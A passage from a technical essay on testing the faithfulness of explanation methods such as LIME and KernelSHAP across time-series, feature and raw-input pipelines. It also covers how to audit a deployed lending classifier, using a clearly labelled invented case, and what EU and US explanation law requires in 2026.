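Several studies keep the classifier fixed and vary only the explanation space. In *Time is Not Enough*, Chung, Jo and colleagues (2024) trained three kinds of neural network on raw signals from nine public data sets. They explained the networks using segments of 16 time steps, and again using time-frequency features, each of which is one frequency band within one 16-step window. They matched the lengths to make the two spaces comparable. Their faithfulness score is the average fall in a class's probability after removing the top feature, so higher is better. RISE, the third method below,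 rates a feature by the average output over random masks that keep it.

| Method | Time | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.139 | 0.146 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.131 | 0.128 |
| RISE | 0.135 | 0.143 |

The paper concludes that time-frequency is the better space. Of the six methods tested in both spaces, three of them the paper's own, all but KernelSHAP scored better in time-frequency. But each method's scores in the two spaces differed by at most 0.008, while the standard deviations across the three networks were between 0.02 and 0.08. Large differences between networks could hide a small but consistent advantage, and the paper doesn't report the difference between spaces for each network. A second table also gives RISE a time-frequency score of 0.128 on what seems to be the same test, which would make RISE another exception.

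Even when segments and windows are the same length, zeroing a segment removes every frequency in it, while deleting a time-frequency feature removes only one band. Chung and colleagues acknowledge this and argue that the time-frequency features did well despite the handicap. Their argument is fair, but the size of the handicap is unknown and depends on the window. On one set of heart recordings, doubling the window from 64 to 128 steps raised LIME's score from 0.064 to 0.155 and KernelSHAP's from 0.059 to 0.150. These increases are more than ten times the average difference between the two spaces.

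In *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers*, Vielhaben, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2023) equalised deletions differently, by deleting the same percentage of samples as of frequencies. Their virtual inspection layer moves the explanation from samples to frequencies, much as Rezaei and Liu's recipe does. For the network they explained, which recognises spoken digits, deleting 1% means zeroing 80 of the 8,000 samples or 40 of the 4,000 frequencies.

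In *FreqRISE*, Brüsch, Wickstrøm and colleagues (2024) trained a network of the same design on the same collection of recordings. They adapted RISE to mask frequencies, and tested explanations by deleting between 5% and 50% of the features. The table gives the area under the deletion curve for both studies, so lower is better. Only numbers within a row are comparable, because the two studies scaled their curves differently. LRP is the backward-pass method from the heart-signal tests.

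| Study and method | Time | Frequency | Time-frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vielhaben and colleagues, LRP | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| Vielhaben and colleagues, integrated gradients | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.31 |
| Brüsch and colleagues, LRP | 0.144 | 0.128 | 0.134 |
| Brüsch and colleagues, integrated gradients | 0.121 | 0.150 | 0.127 |
| Brüsch and colleagues, RISE | 0.207 | 0.119 | 0.076 |

In the second study, the best space for the same network differs from method to method. The studies also disagree about integrated gradients, which did better on frequencies than on time points in one study but worse in the other. In insertion tests by Vielhaben and colleagues, where higher scores are better, integrated gradients scored 0.60 for frequencies and 0.34 for time points, while LRP scored 0.66 and 0.73. They warn that such tests can't accurately compare spaces, because setting features to zero creates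 unfamiliar inputs and the effect may differ between spaces.

Some gaps are much larger. In *Time series saliency maps*, Kechris, Dan and Atienza (2025) explained a network that estimates heart rate from a wrist sensor. Deleting the top 3% of frequencies changed the estimate by 66 beats per minute on average, while deleting the top 3% of time points changed it by 10. But two perfect explanations could produce a gap like this, because a pulse occupies a few frequencies and nearly all time points, so 3% of the frequencies can contain most of it.

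The replacement value can also change which space looks better. On the PAM data set, Kechris and colleagues used the cumulative prediction difference to compare their frequency attributions with TIMING, which attributes to time points. The frequency attributions scored 0.207 and TIMING 0.463 when the replacement values were averages, but 0.624 and 0.602 when they were zeros.

### Classifiers with different inputs

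*Evaluating Explanation Methods for Deep Learning in Security* comes closer to comparing engineered and raw inputs. In it, Warnecke, Arp and colleagues (2019) rebuilt four security systems from the literature and applied six explanation methods to them. One system detects malicious PDF files from 135 engineered features, such as the number of fonts. Another detects malicious Android apps from thousands of features, such as requested permissions. A third looks for vulnerabilities in snippets of 50 code tokens, and the last detects malicious apps from their raw bytecode, which can contain 520,000 instructions. The scores for each method are areas under the deletion curve, so lower is better.

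| Input | Accuracy | LIME | KernelSHAP | Integrated gradients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDF features | 99.4% | 0.257 | 0.565 | 0.206 |
| App features | 98.0% | 0.580 | 0.891 | 0.446 |
| Code tokens | 90.8% | 0.571 | 0.869 | 0.574 |
| Raw bytecode | 94.9% | 0.919 | 0.966 | 0.499 |

LIME seems far more faithful for engineered PDF features than for raw bytecode, but these rows also differ in data, task, network and accuracy. The deletions differ too, because Warnecke and colleagues set PDF and app features to zero, replaced tokens with a list of zeros and replaced instructions with ones that do nothing. LIME used 500 altered copies in every case, which is almost four per PDF feature but only about one for every thousand instructions in the largest apps.

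Integrated gradients is a useful control because it was tested on the same networks with the same deletions. Its score is also worse for bytecode than for PDF features, so part of LIME's decline may not be due to LIME, and the gap between the two methods is more informative. LIME's score is 0.05 worse than that of integrated gradients for PDF features, 0.13 worse for app features and 0.42 worse for bytecode. For code tokens the two are practically equal, even though LIME's score is more than twice its score for PDF features. The bytecode result is good evidence that LIME, with 500 copies, missed instructions that mattered to the network, but it doesn't show that LIME would fail with more copies or larger pieces of code.

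The number of features also affects rerun agreement. LIME's top ten features overlapped by 0.446 between runs for both PDF features and code tokens. Two random lists of ten would overlap by 0.07 on average when drawn from 135 PDF features, and by 0.20 when drawn from 50 tokens. After subtracting chance and rescaling so that perfect agreement is 1, LIME scores about 0.40 for the PDF features and 0.31 for the tokens. For bytecode, LIME's overlap was 0.04, meaning that two lists of 50 instructions shared two on average, and KernelSHAP's was 0.007.

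Zero has an unusual meaning in the app features, where it marks something as absent. Deleting a suspicious permission can make a malicious app look harmless, but deleting a harmless feature rarely makes an app look malicious. Only 31% of the harmless apps had at least 5% of their altered copies classified as malicious. For most of the others, the classifier's output varied too little for LIME and KernelSHAP to produce a meaningful explanation. A faithfulness score for these features therefore depends heavily on how many of the tested apps are malicious.

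No published study seems to test the faithfulness of LIME or KernelSHAP on engineered, generated and raw inputs for the same task. Some recent papers on network traffic come close. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) computes flow statistics, packet sequences and byte tokens from the same flows, but feeds them all to one model. *Shortcut in Generalization* (2026) trains classifiers on named packet fields and on raw bytes, but explicitly does not treat its analysis of the fields as an explanation of the byte models. *Evaluating explainable AI for deep learning-based network intrusion detection system alert classification* (2025) measures the faithfulness of LIME, SHAP and two other methods on 2,000 alerts, but for only one network and one representation. For time series, *Statistical comparisons of time-series feature sets on classification tasks* (2026) compares generated feature sets, including catch22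 and the 783 features of tsfresh, by how well they classify.

### How to run a fair comparison

A fair comparison for the bearing problem would use the same vibration recordings and fault labels for all three pipelines. The first computes ten engineered statistics, the second computes several hundred generated features, and the third passes on the raw samples. The tester should divide the recordings into training and test sets before computing anything, so that all three get the same split. *Shortcut in Generalization* similarly groups its packets using the original traffic records, before any masking. If windows from one machine end up in both sets, a network that reads raw samples may learn to recognise the machine, while a classifier with ten statistics may have to learn what a fault looks like. The test would then compare classifiers that have learned different things.

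The classifiers should also be about equally accurate. A less accurate one is often less confident, and a probability that starts at 0.6 can't fall as far as one that starts at 0.99. Chung and colleagues avoided much of this problem by choosing data sets that networks can classify almost perfectly. If no such data are available, the tester can limit the test to windows that all three pipelines classify correctly with similar confidence, though these may be easier than most. Weakening the best classifier is riskier, because it may change which features the classifier uses.

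Equally accurate classifiers can differ in how easy they are to explain, because a linear surrogate fits smooth outputs better than abrupt ones. Training the same type of network on all three inputs, and a forest on the statistics and the generated features, would help show whether the faithfulness ranking of the inputs depends on the type of classifier.

#### Using the same explanation space

The three pipelines can share an explanation space if the tester alters the recording and recomputes the features each time, so that every deletion makes the same change to the same recording. Vielhaben and colleagues used a shared space to compare two classifiers that labeled voices as male or female, one trained on waveforms and the other on frequency strengths. Their frequency attributions had an average correlation of only 0.43. The waveform classifier used the basic pitch of the voice and its overtones,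 while the other used mostly the basic pitch. The classifiers therefore probably relied on different evidence, but the comparison doesn't show which explanation was more faithful. Their accuracies also differed, at 92% and 98%.

A practical choice for the bearing is to cut each window into 12 slices. There are only $2^{12}=4096$ ways to keep or remove 12 slices, so the tester can query each pipeline on all of them with fewer queries than LIME's default of 5,000. From the stored outputs, the tester can compute exact Shapley values for the chosen replacement and the deletion curve for every possible order. The tester can also run LIME and KernelSHAP on the same number of stored outputs, such as 100, 500 or 2,000, and check whether a difference between pipelines disappears as that number grows. LIME's limit on the number of reported features should be the same for all three pipelines, or switched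 off.

Twelve slices of about 21 milliseconds are too coarse to show single ball strikes. Time slices also suit some classifiers better than others, as the oscillation and the spike showed, so the tester should repeat the comparison with 12 frequency bands. These results describe the pipelines. Checking whether LIME's attribution to the kurtosis column is right requires a separate test on the columns themselves.

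#### Random and best orders

Every pipeline needs its own random baseline. *Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* by He (2023) reports that random selection can beat real explanation methods on traditional faithfulness tests, especially for complex data. *FLEXtime* (2024) includes such a baseline by zeroing random frequencies. Brüsch and colleagues add a second baseline that deletes the features with the largest amplitude first. An explanation that can't beat this second baseline may only reflect the signal's amplitude.

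Since a random baseline alone doesn't make scores comparable, the tester also needs the best possible order, which the 4,096 stored outputs provide. If $A$ is the area under the deletion curve, a comparable score is

$$Q=\frac{A_{\text{random}}-A}{A_{\text{random}}-A_{\text{best}}}$$

$Q$ is 1 for the best order, 0 for an average random order and negative for anything worse. In the table of oscillations and spikes, the exact attributions get 1 in three of the four cases. For the oscillation in time, $Q$ is 0/0 because the test doesn't separate good orders from bad ones. The tester should report how often this happens instead of silently dropping those windows. Differences in $Q$ between pipelines also need to exceed the variation from rerunning each method with other random seeds.

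$Q$ still depends on the replacement value, so the tester should repeat the test with at least two values. The altered recordings should also be physically possible wherever the tester can arrange it. El-Mahmoud and colleagues extend their theorem to faithfulness tests, showing that two classifiers that agree on every valid input can get different scores if outputs for impossible inputs affect the score.

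#### A known answer for each representation

A known-answer test can go further by giving all three pipelines the same rule. Suppose the rule is "faulty if the oscillation at the ball-strike frequency is strong". In the first pipeline, the oscillation's strength is one of ten named columns. In the second, it is one of several hundred generated columns, some of them near-duplicates. In the third, a small handmade network measures it from the raw samples. All three pipelines make the same prediction for every recording, so LIME must give them identical explanations in the shared space if it uses the same random draws, and any difference means there is a mistake in the code.

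Attributions to each pipeline's own inputs show how the representation affects LIME's recall and precision. LIME has to find one column among ten, one among several hundred, or an oscillation spread over 16,000 samples. The classifier behaves the same way in every case, so it can't cause a difference in either measure.

Kechris and colleagues built a network that could serve as a model for the third pipeline. It has one filter that passes frequencies below 2.5 Hz and another that passes those above, and it averages the positive part of each filter's output. They show that for a pure wave, each average equals the wave's amplitude times the filter's gain at that frequency, divided by π. The correct frequency attribution follows directly from this formula.

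Resolution also limits known-answer scores. Vielhaben and colleagues trained a network to detect combinations of four frequencies and measured how much of the positive attribution went to the right ones. LRP scored 0.94 when it attributed to frequencies over the whole record. With time-frequency windows a tenth as long as the record, it scored 0.36, because short windows can't separate neighbouring frequencies. Both scores are for the same network, so a low score in one space doesn't necessarily mean the method explained the classifier wrongly.

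#### With and without retraining

Finally, the tester should run the deletion tests both with the original classifiers, where unfamiliar inputs can distort the result, and after retraining, where the change of classifier can. A retrained classifier can recover more of the lost information in some representations than in others. If the tester deletes generated columns but leaves near-duplicates, accuracy may hardly fall after retraining, even if the original classifier used exactly the deleted columns. Deleting slices of the recording avoids this particular problem.

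Three pipelines, three sets of attributions (LIME, KernelSHAP and random) and five deletion levels require 45 training runs, or 225 with five random seeds each. The tester also has to explain every training window. If the same representation scores highest with and without retraining, unfamiliar inputs are unlikely to be the reason. If the ranking changes, the tester can't say which representation has the more faithful explanations, and the known-answer results are the better guide.

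## Auditing a deployed classifier with local explanations

Most auditors have one deployed classifier rather than three pipelines to compare, and they want to know whether it relies on a feature that it shouldn't. The law may forbid using the feature, as with race in lending, or the feature may be spurious, like the hum of a test rig in recordings of cracked bearings.

Local explanations can help the auditor decide where to look. But even an attribution clearly above the noise floor needs to be confirmed, since it may reflect the classifier's response to impossible inputs. To confirm it, the auditor needs just one pair of records that could both exist, differ only in the suspected feature and get different outputs.

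Showing that the classifier *doesn't* use a feature is much harder, because that is a claim about every such pair. An attribution near zero doesn't prove it, because a limit on the number of features, the choice of background or coarse bins like those Hwang and colleagues tested can all hide a feature that matters. A combined score such as Ralinirina and colleagues' Trust Score doesn't help either, since it isn't about any particular feature. Providers can also manipulate explanations, so auditors should compute their own whenever they can.

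### Checking explanations from outside

A consumer group may have only the decisions and explanations its members received. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) work out how many of these an auditor would need to check the explanations against the decisions.

They define a local explanation of a classifier $f$ at a record $x$ as a pair $(R_x, g_x)$, where $R_x$ is a region containing $x$ and $g_x$ is a simple classifier meant to imitate $f$ inside that region. For example, a lender might tell a rejected applicant that it rejects everyone with an income below \$2,000 a month, debts above \$10,000 and less than a year at their bank. Here $R_x$ is the set of people who fit this description, and $g_x$ outputs "reject" for all of them.

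The local loss is the share of people in the region for whom the explanation gives the wrong decision:

$$L(x)=\Pr\big[g_x(x')\neq f(x')\,\big|\,x'\in R_x\big]$$

The auditor chooses a limit $\gamma$, such as 20%, and wants to estimate how many of the provider's explanations have a local loss of at least $\gamma$. The auditor sees $n$ randomly drawn records with their decisions and explanations, but can't choose the records or run the classifier.

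The difficulty is finding enough people in each region. If one applicant in 1,000 fits the lender's description, then 10,000 applications include about ten who do, and the auditor can count how many of them the lender approved. If only one in 100,000 fits, there is probably nobody to compare with the rejected applicant, and the lender's claim is uncheckable. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call the share of the population in the smallest region the locality, $\lambda$. They prove that an auditor can fail when

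$$n\le\frac{c_0}{\epsilon\,\lambda^{1-c_1\epsilon}}$$

where $\epsilon$ is the larger of two error tolerances and $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. With no more records than this, every auditing procedure has some classifier and some set of explanations for which its estimate is wrong at least a third of the time. They also describe a procedure that succeeds with a number of records roughly proportional to $1/\lambda$, if the tolerances stay fixed. Halving the size of the regions therefore roughly doubles the number of records the auditor needs.

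The regions can be extremely small when there are many features. In one of Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg's examples, the data lie on three spheres with the same centre, and the classifier puts the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. For any point on the outer sphere, a linear explanation that applies within a ball is either wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or applies to at most $3^{1-d}$ of all the data, where $d$ is the number of features. That limit is one record in about 20,000 with ten features and one in 69 trillion with 30.

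The lower bound requires $\gamma$ to be below 1/3, both tolerances to be below 1/48 and the locality to be smaller than the square of one of the tolerances. It also requires every record to have at least one feature whose value other records almost never repeat exactly. A table with only categorical features can violate this condition. Most importantly, the bound concerns the worst case. It shows that no procedure works for every classifier and every set of explanations, but a particular lender's explanations may still be easy to check.

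The framework best fits if-then rules, such as those from Anchors. It fits LIME less well because a LIME explanation normally comes without a stated region. LIME's default neighbourhood for tables is so wide that having too few records might not be the main problem, but a linear model is more likely to fit badly over such a wide area. The framework does not cover Shapley values because they come with neither a region nor a local classifier.

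Even with enough records, an auditor would learn only how well an explanation fits the classifier locally, on real people's records instead of altered copies. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg stress that a low loss is necessary but not sufficient for trust. In Rudin's example, a rule based on race could match the rearrest predictions fairly well, although the classifier used only age and criminal record. A consumer group that checked this rule against the decisions might accept it.

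They conclude that outsiders can't guarantee that such explanations are trustworthy and that auditors need more access to the model, but they leave open what kind would be enough. For a question about one feature, being able to submit altered records already helps a great deal, because the auditor can create the comparisons instead of having to find them in the data.

### Does a small average clear a feature?

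An auditor who can run the classifier might compute Shapley values for thousands of people, average their absolute values for each feature, and clear any feature whose average is close to zero. Many scientists use such averages to discard features. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) shows that doing so is unsafe even if the average is exactly zero. The paper's example is a function on a ring of points in two dimensions, but a small table can show the same problem.

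Suppose a loan form asks for a first and a second choice from three repayment days, and doesn't accept the same day twice. Out of every eight applicants, three choose day 1 and then day 3, and each of the other five possible pairs has one applicant. The classifier's output is as follows:

| First choice | Output if the second choice differs | Output if both choices are the same |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
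| Day 2 | 0.80 | 0 |
| Day 3 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

The last column never applies to a real form, so the output for every real applicant depends only on the first choice. But if these applicants also serve as the background data, the first choice has a Shapley value of exactly zero for all of them.

Suppose an applicant chose day 3 and then day 1 and has an output of 0.90, while the average for all applicants is 0.80. If the first choice is added first, the method combines day 3 with other people's second choices. Half of those are also day 3, which makes the form impossible, so the average output falls to 0.50 and the first choice gets −0.30. If the first choice is added last, it raises the output from 0.60 to 0.90 and gets +0.30. These average to zero, so the method attributes the whole 0.10 difference between the applicant's output and the average to the second choice.

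As a remedy, Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that the auditor shuffle each column of the table separately before running KernelSHAP, so that the table contains all kinds of combinations of values, including impossible ones. They prove that a feature's Shapley value is zero for every such combination if and only if the function ignores the feature on all of them. In a large table with the proportions above, shuffling raises the first choice's average absolute Shapley value from 0 to about 0.14.

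For averages that are small but not zero, they prove a weaker guarantee. Suppose the classifier has $d$ features and outputs between 0 and 1, and a feature's average absolute Shapley value on the shuffled data is at most $\epsilon$. Then some function $g$ that doesn't use the feature satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(f(x)-g(x))^2\big]<d^2\epsilon$$

where the expectation is also over shuffled data. A similar bound holds for KernelSHAP, with an extra term for the error from using a finite sample. It holds whether or not KernelSHAP approximates the true Shapley values well.

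The bound gives an auditor little assurance. With eight features and an average of 0.002, the bound is 0.128, which allows a typical difference of 0.36 between $f$ and $g$. To guarantee a typical difference below 0.05, the average would have to be below 0.00004. Even then, $f$ and $g$ could differ greatly for a few people, since a mean squared difference of 0.0025 is compatible with a difference of 0.5 for one record in 100.

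The shuffled test can also flag a feature that affects no real decision. For example, the classifier uses the second choice of repayment day only to detect forms that can't exist. No test on the columns can find a feature that has no column of its own. If the feature step has merged a person's marital status into another column, marital status has no Shapley value to average.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues write that there are better ways to eliminate features, and that they wanted to make an existing practice sound. In an audit, the shuffled average is useful for looking for leads that the ordinary average misses. I wouldn't use it to rule out a feature unless the average were zero or almost zero.

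### An invented lending case

Changing the suspected feature directly, in records that could exist, gives stronger evidence than either kind of average. But the auditor has to prepare the test carefully. The following case and all its numbers are invented.

A US lender uses an application form and a year of bank transactions to decide on personal loans. Each transaction has a date, an amount and a type code such as "wages" or "public assistance". The feature step turns these records into eight columns: monthly income, payroll share, income variability, average balance, overdrafts, existing debt, amount requested and years with the bank. Boosted trees then estimate the probability of default, and the lender rejects applicants whose estimate is above 0.20.

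A consumer group suspects that the lender treats public assistance worse than wages. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids discrimination based on the receipt of public assistance, according to Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* (2026).

#### Obtaining the whole pipeline

The lender offers the auditor access to the classifier, which takes the eight columns as input. None of them is called "public assistance", so an explanation of the classifier alone could not list it. The auditor declines and asks for access to the feature step as well.

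Once she has both, she runs 500 old applications through them and compares the results with the lender's logs. The outputs match for 488, and the other 12 date from before the lender changed its transaction codes. She limits the audit to applications made since the change and records the version of each component, because her findings may not hold for a different version.

#### Recording the encodings

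The auditor reads the code that computes each column. Payroll share is the fraction of a person's income coded as "wages". Income variability is the standard deviation of monthly wages divided by their mean, capped at 1. For someone without wages, the division would be by zero, so the feature step enters 1.

A person who receives exactly \$1,900 in public assistance on the same day every month is therefore represented to the classifier as having the most irregular income possible. The auditor would have had no reason to connect "income variability" with public assistance if she hadn't read the code. She decides to watch this column as well as payroll share.

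#### Choosing the question

The complaint is about the source of people's income, which is recorded in the file but not in the columns. The auditor therefore decides that her conclusion must be about the pipeline. She will still explain how the classifier uses its columns, but only to find out how the source of income might affect the output.

#### Measuring the noise floor

With only eight columns, KernelSHAP's attributions are exact for a given background, but a different background could change them. The auditor draws ten backgrounds of 100 applications each. The attributions of the two suspected columns typically change by 0.004 and 0.006 between backgrounds, so she decides not to interpret anything below 0.01.

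She also submits the same 50 files to the pipeline twice and gets identical outputs, so any change in output in the direct test will be due to her change to the file.

#### Running a known-answer check

Next, the auditor keeps the real feature step and replaces the trees with a rule that outputs 0.30 if the payroll share is below 50% and 0.10 otherwise. About 10% of applicants are below 50%, so the average output is 0.12. For an applicant without wages, KernelSHAP correctly assigns 0.18 to the payroll share and zero to every other column.

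LIME with its default settings gives the payroll share zero weight because 80% of applicants have a payroll share of exactly 100%. All three quartiles are therefore 100%, and LIME puts everyone in the same bin, so the feature doesn't vary in the data used to fit the surrogate. This could easily happen in real audits, because a forbidden feature often concerns a minority of applicants. The auditor could turn off LIME's bins and repeat the check, but she decides to use only KernelSHAP.

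She also checks the script she will use to alter the files. Changing a deposit's code should not affect the output of a rule that uses only the average balance, and it doesn't in any of the files she tries.

#### Looking for leads

The auditor draws 400 applicants at random from those whose only income is public assistance and explains the real classifier's output for each. On average, income variability adds 0.045 to the predicted probability of default and payroll share adds 0.018. Both exceed her limit of 0.01, so she has two features to investigate.

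She would have gone on to the direct test even if both had been below the limit, because the consumer group's complaint was reason enough and a low attribution wouldn't have resolved it.

#### Changing the source of income

In each of the 400 files, the auditor changes the code of the public assistance deposits to "wages" but keeps their dates and amounts. A wage earner could have the resulting file. She then recomputes all eight columns and runs the classifier.

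For the applicant with \$1,900 a month, the payroll share rises from 0 to 100% and income variability falls from 1 to 0. The predicted probability of default falls from 0.23 to 0.16, so the lender would have approved the loan.

| What the auditor changes | Predicted probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.23 | reject |
| Payroll share column only | 0.21 | reject |
| Income variability column only | 0.18 | approve |
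| Source of income in the file | 0.16 | approve |

This applicant's deposits are the same every month, so the file could never have both a payroll share of 100% and an income variability of 1. An auditor who changed only the column with the suspicious name would have created that impossible combination and concluded that the source of income made no difference to this decision.

The lender rejected 172 of the 400 applicants before the change and would reject 124 after it. The other 48 would get a loan, and nobody would lose one. These 48 outcomes are certain because the pipeline always gives the same output for the same file. Among all applicants who live on public assistance, an estimated 12% would get a loan because of the change (95% confidence interval about 9% to 15%).

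The auditor concludes that the pipeline relies on whether income is coded "wages", and that this changes decisions. A lawyer has to decide whether that is unlawful discrimination. Since 21 July 2026, the regulation that implements the Act no longer recognises the "effects test" (disparate impact), according to Cooley's *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B* (2026). A comparison of rejection rates between groups may therefore carry less legal weight. The auditor's finding doesn't depend on such a comparison, because it comes from pairs of files that differ only in the source of income.

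If the alteration had changed no decisions in the 400 random files, the auditor could have said with 95% confidence that it would change fewer than about 0.75% of decisions for such applicants. That limit is useful, and neither KernelSHAP nor LIME could have provided it. But it would not prove that the pipeline never uses the source of income.

#### Reporting what the test left out

The auditor's report has to list what she didn't test. She didn't change the deposit dates, so if public assistance usually arrives on a particular day and some column reflects that day, her test couldn't detect that column's effect. She also didn't test people with mixed incomes, other forbidden grounds such as marital status, or decisions in which a loan officer overruled the classifier.

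The lender may respond by removing the two columns and retraining the trees. The new classifier might still depend on the source of income through the remaining columns, so the auditor would have to repeat the direct test.

The procedure is similar for a spurious feature in a raw signal. To test whether a bearing classifier uses the hum of a test rig, the auditor can add a recorded hum to windows from other machines, or filter the hum out of windows from the rig, and rerun the whole pipeline. Filtering may also remove part of the fault signal, so adding the hum is usually the cleaner test.

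### What the law requires in December 2026

Legal duties to explain decisions don't require anything like this audit. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions based on a high-risk AI system, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider its impact on their health, safety or fundamental rights to be adverse. The organisation that uses the system must provide "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* notes that systems that evaluate people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

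The article doesn't name LIME, SHAP or any other method, and it doesn't set a test of faithfulness. An explanation that misstates the main elements of a decision arguably isn't meaningful. But the article doesn't specify whether "main elements" means columns, facts in the person's file or broad categories such as "your income".

The right to an explanation in Article 86 of the AI Act has formally applied since 2 August 2026, when the Act became generally applicable. Shortly before that date, the EU adopted an amending law, the AI Omnibus, which postponed the main rules for high-risk systems of this kind to 2 December 2027 (Future of Privacy Forum, *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, 2026). The postponement doesn't affect Article 86, which is in Chapter IX, because the text published by the Council of the EU (2026) postpones only three sections of Chapter III.

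However, the right under Article 86 applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk have been postponed. A lender could argue that nobody can use the right until December 2027. The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules apply, unless their design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030. A lender that doesn't significantly change its classifier's design might therefore never be subject to Article 86. These are readings of the text, and no court seems to have ruled on them yet.

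Applicants in the EU already have another right to an explanation, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). The Austrian credit case concerned this right, and the Court's demand for the procedure and principles "actually applied" comes closer to requiring faithfulness than Article 86 does. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. In its position paper *Consumers’ right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), the European consumer organisation BEUC infers that Article 86 does not apply where the GDPR's right to an explanation does. BEUC nevertheless wants the Court's reasoning to guide the interpretation of Article 86, and it asks the EU for guidelines, warning that the right could become a formality without them.

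US law is more specific about accuracy. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant an adverse-action notice with the reasons. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* recounts that Congress wanted people to learn, for example, that they had not lived in the area long enough. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's (CFPB) official commentary says that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". It adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

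The rule requires only limited faithfulness, since the lender has to name the right factors but not say how much each contributed. It doesn't prescribe a method for finding the factors or a test for checking them. If a lender uses KernelSHAP to choose four reasons, the reasons may depend on whether the background data includes all applicants or only those it approved.

The CFPB withdrew its separate guidance on notices for decisions made with complex algorithms on 12 May 2025, according to its *Withdrawn Guidance* page. It withdrew 67 documents at once and didn't question the content of any of them, according to *Federal Agency Interpretation*, a page by the consumer law organisation NCLC. The requirement to give accurate reasons comes from the regulation and its commentary, so it didn't depend on that guidance. According to the law firm Krieg DeVault, a lender also can't excuse a failure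 to comply by saying its technology is too complicated to understand.

The invented case shows how hard it can be to apply the accuracy requirement to a pipeline. Income variability was the more important of the two suspected columns, so the lender might write "irregular income" in the notice to the applicant with \$1,900 a month. The classifier did score this factor, and KernelSHAP correctly identified it, but the applicant's income was regular. The applicant would probably dispute the stated reason by sending in bank statements that the lender already had, and never learn that the problem was the code on the deposits.
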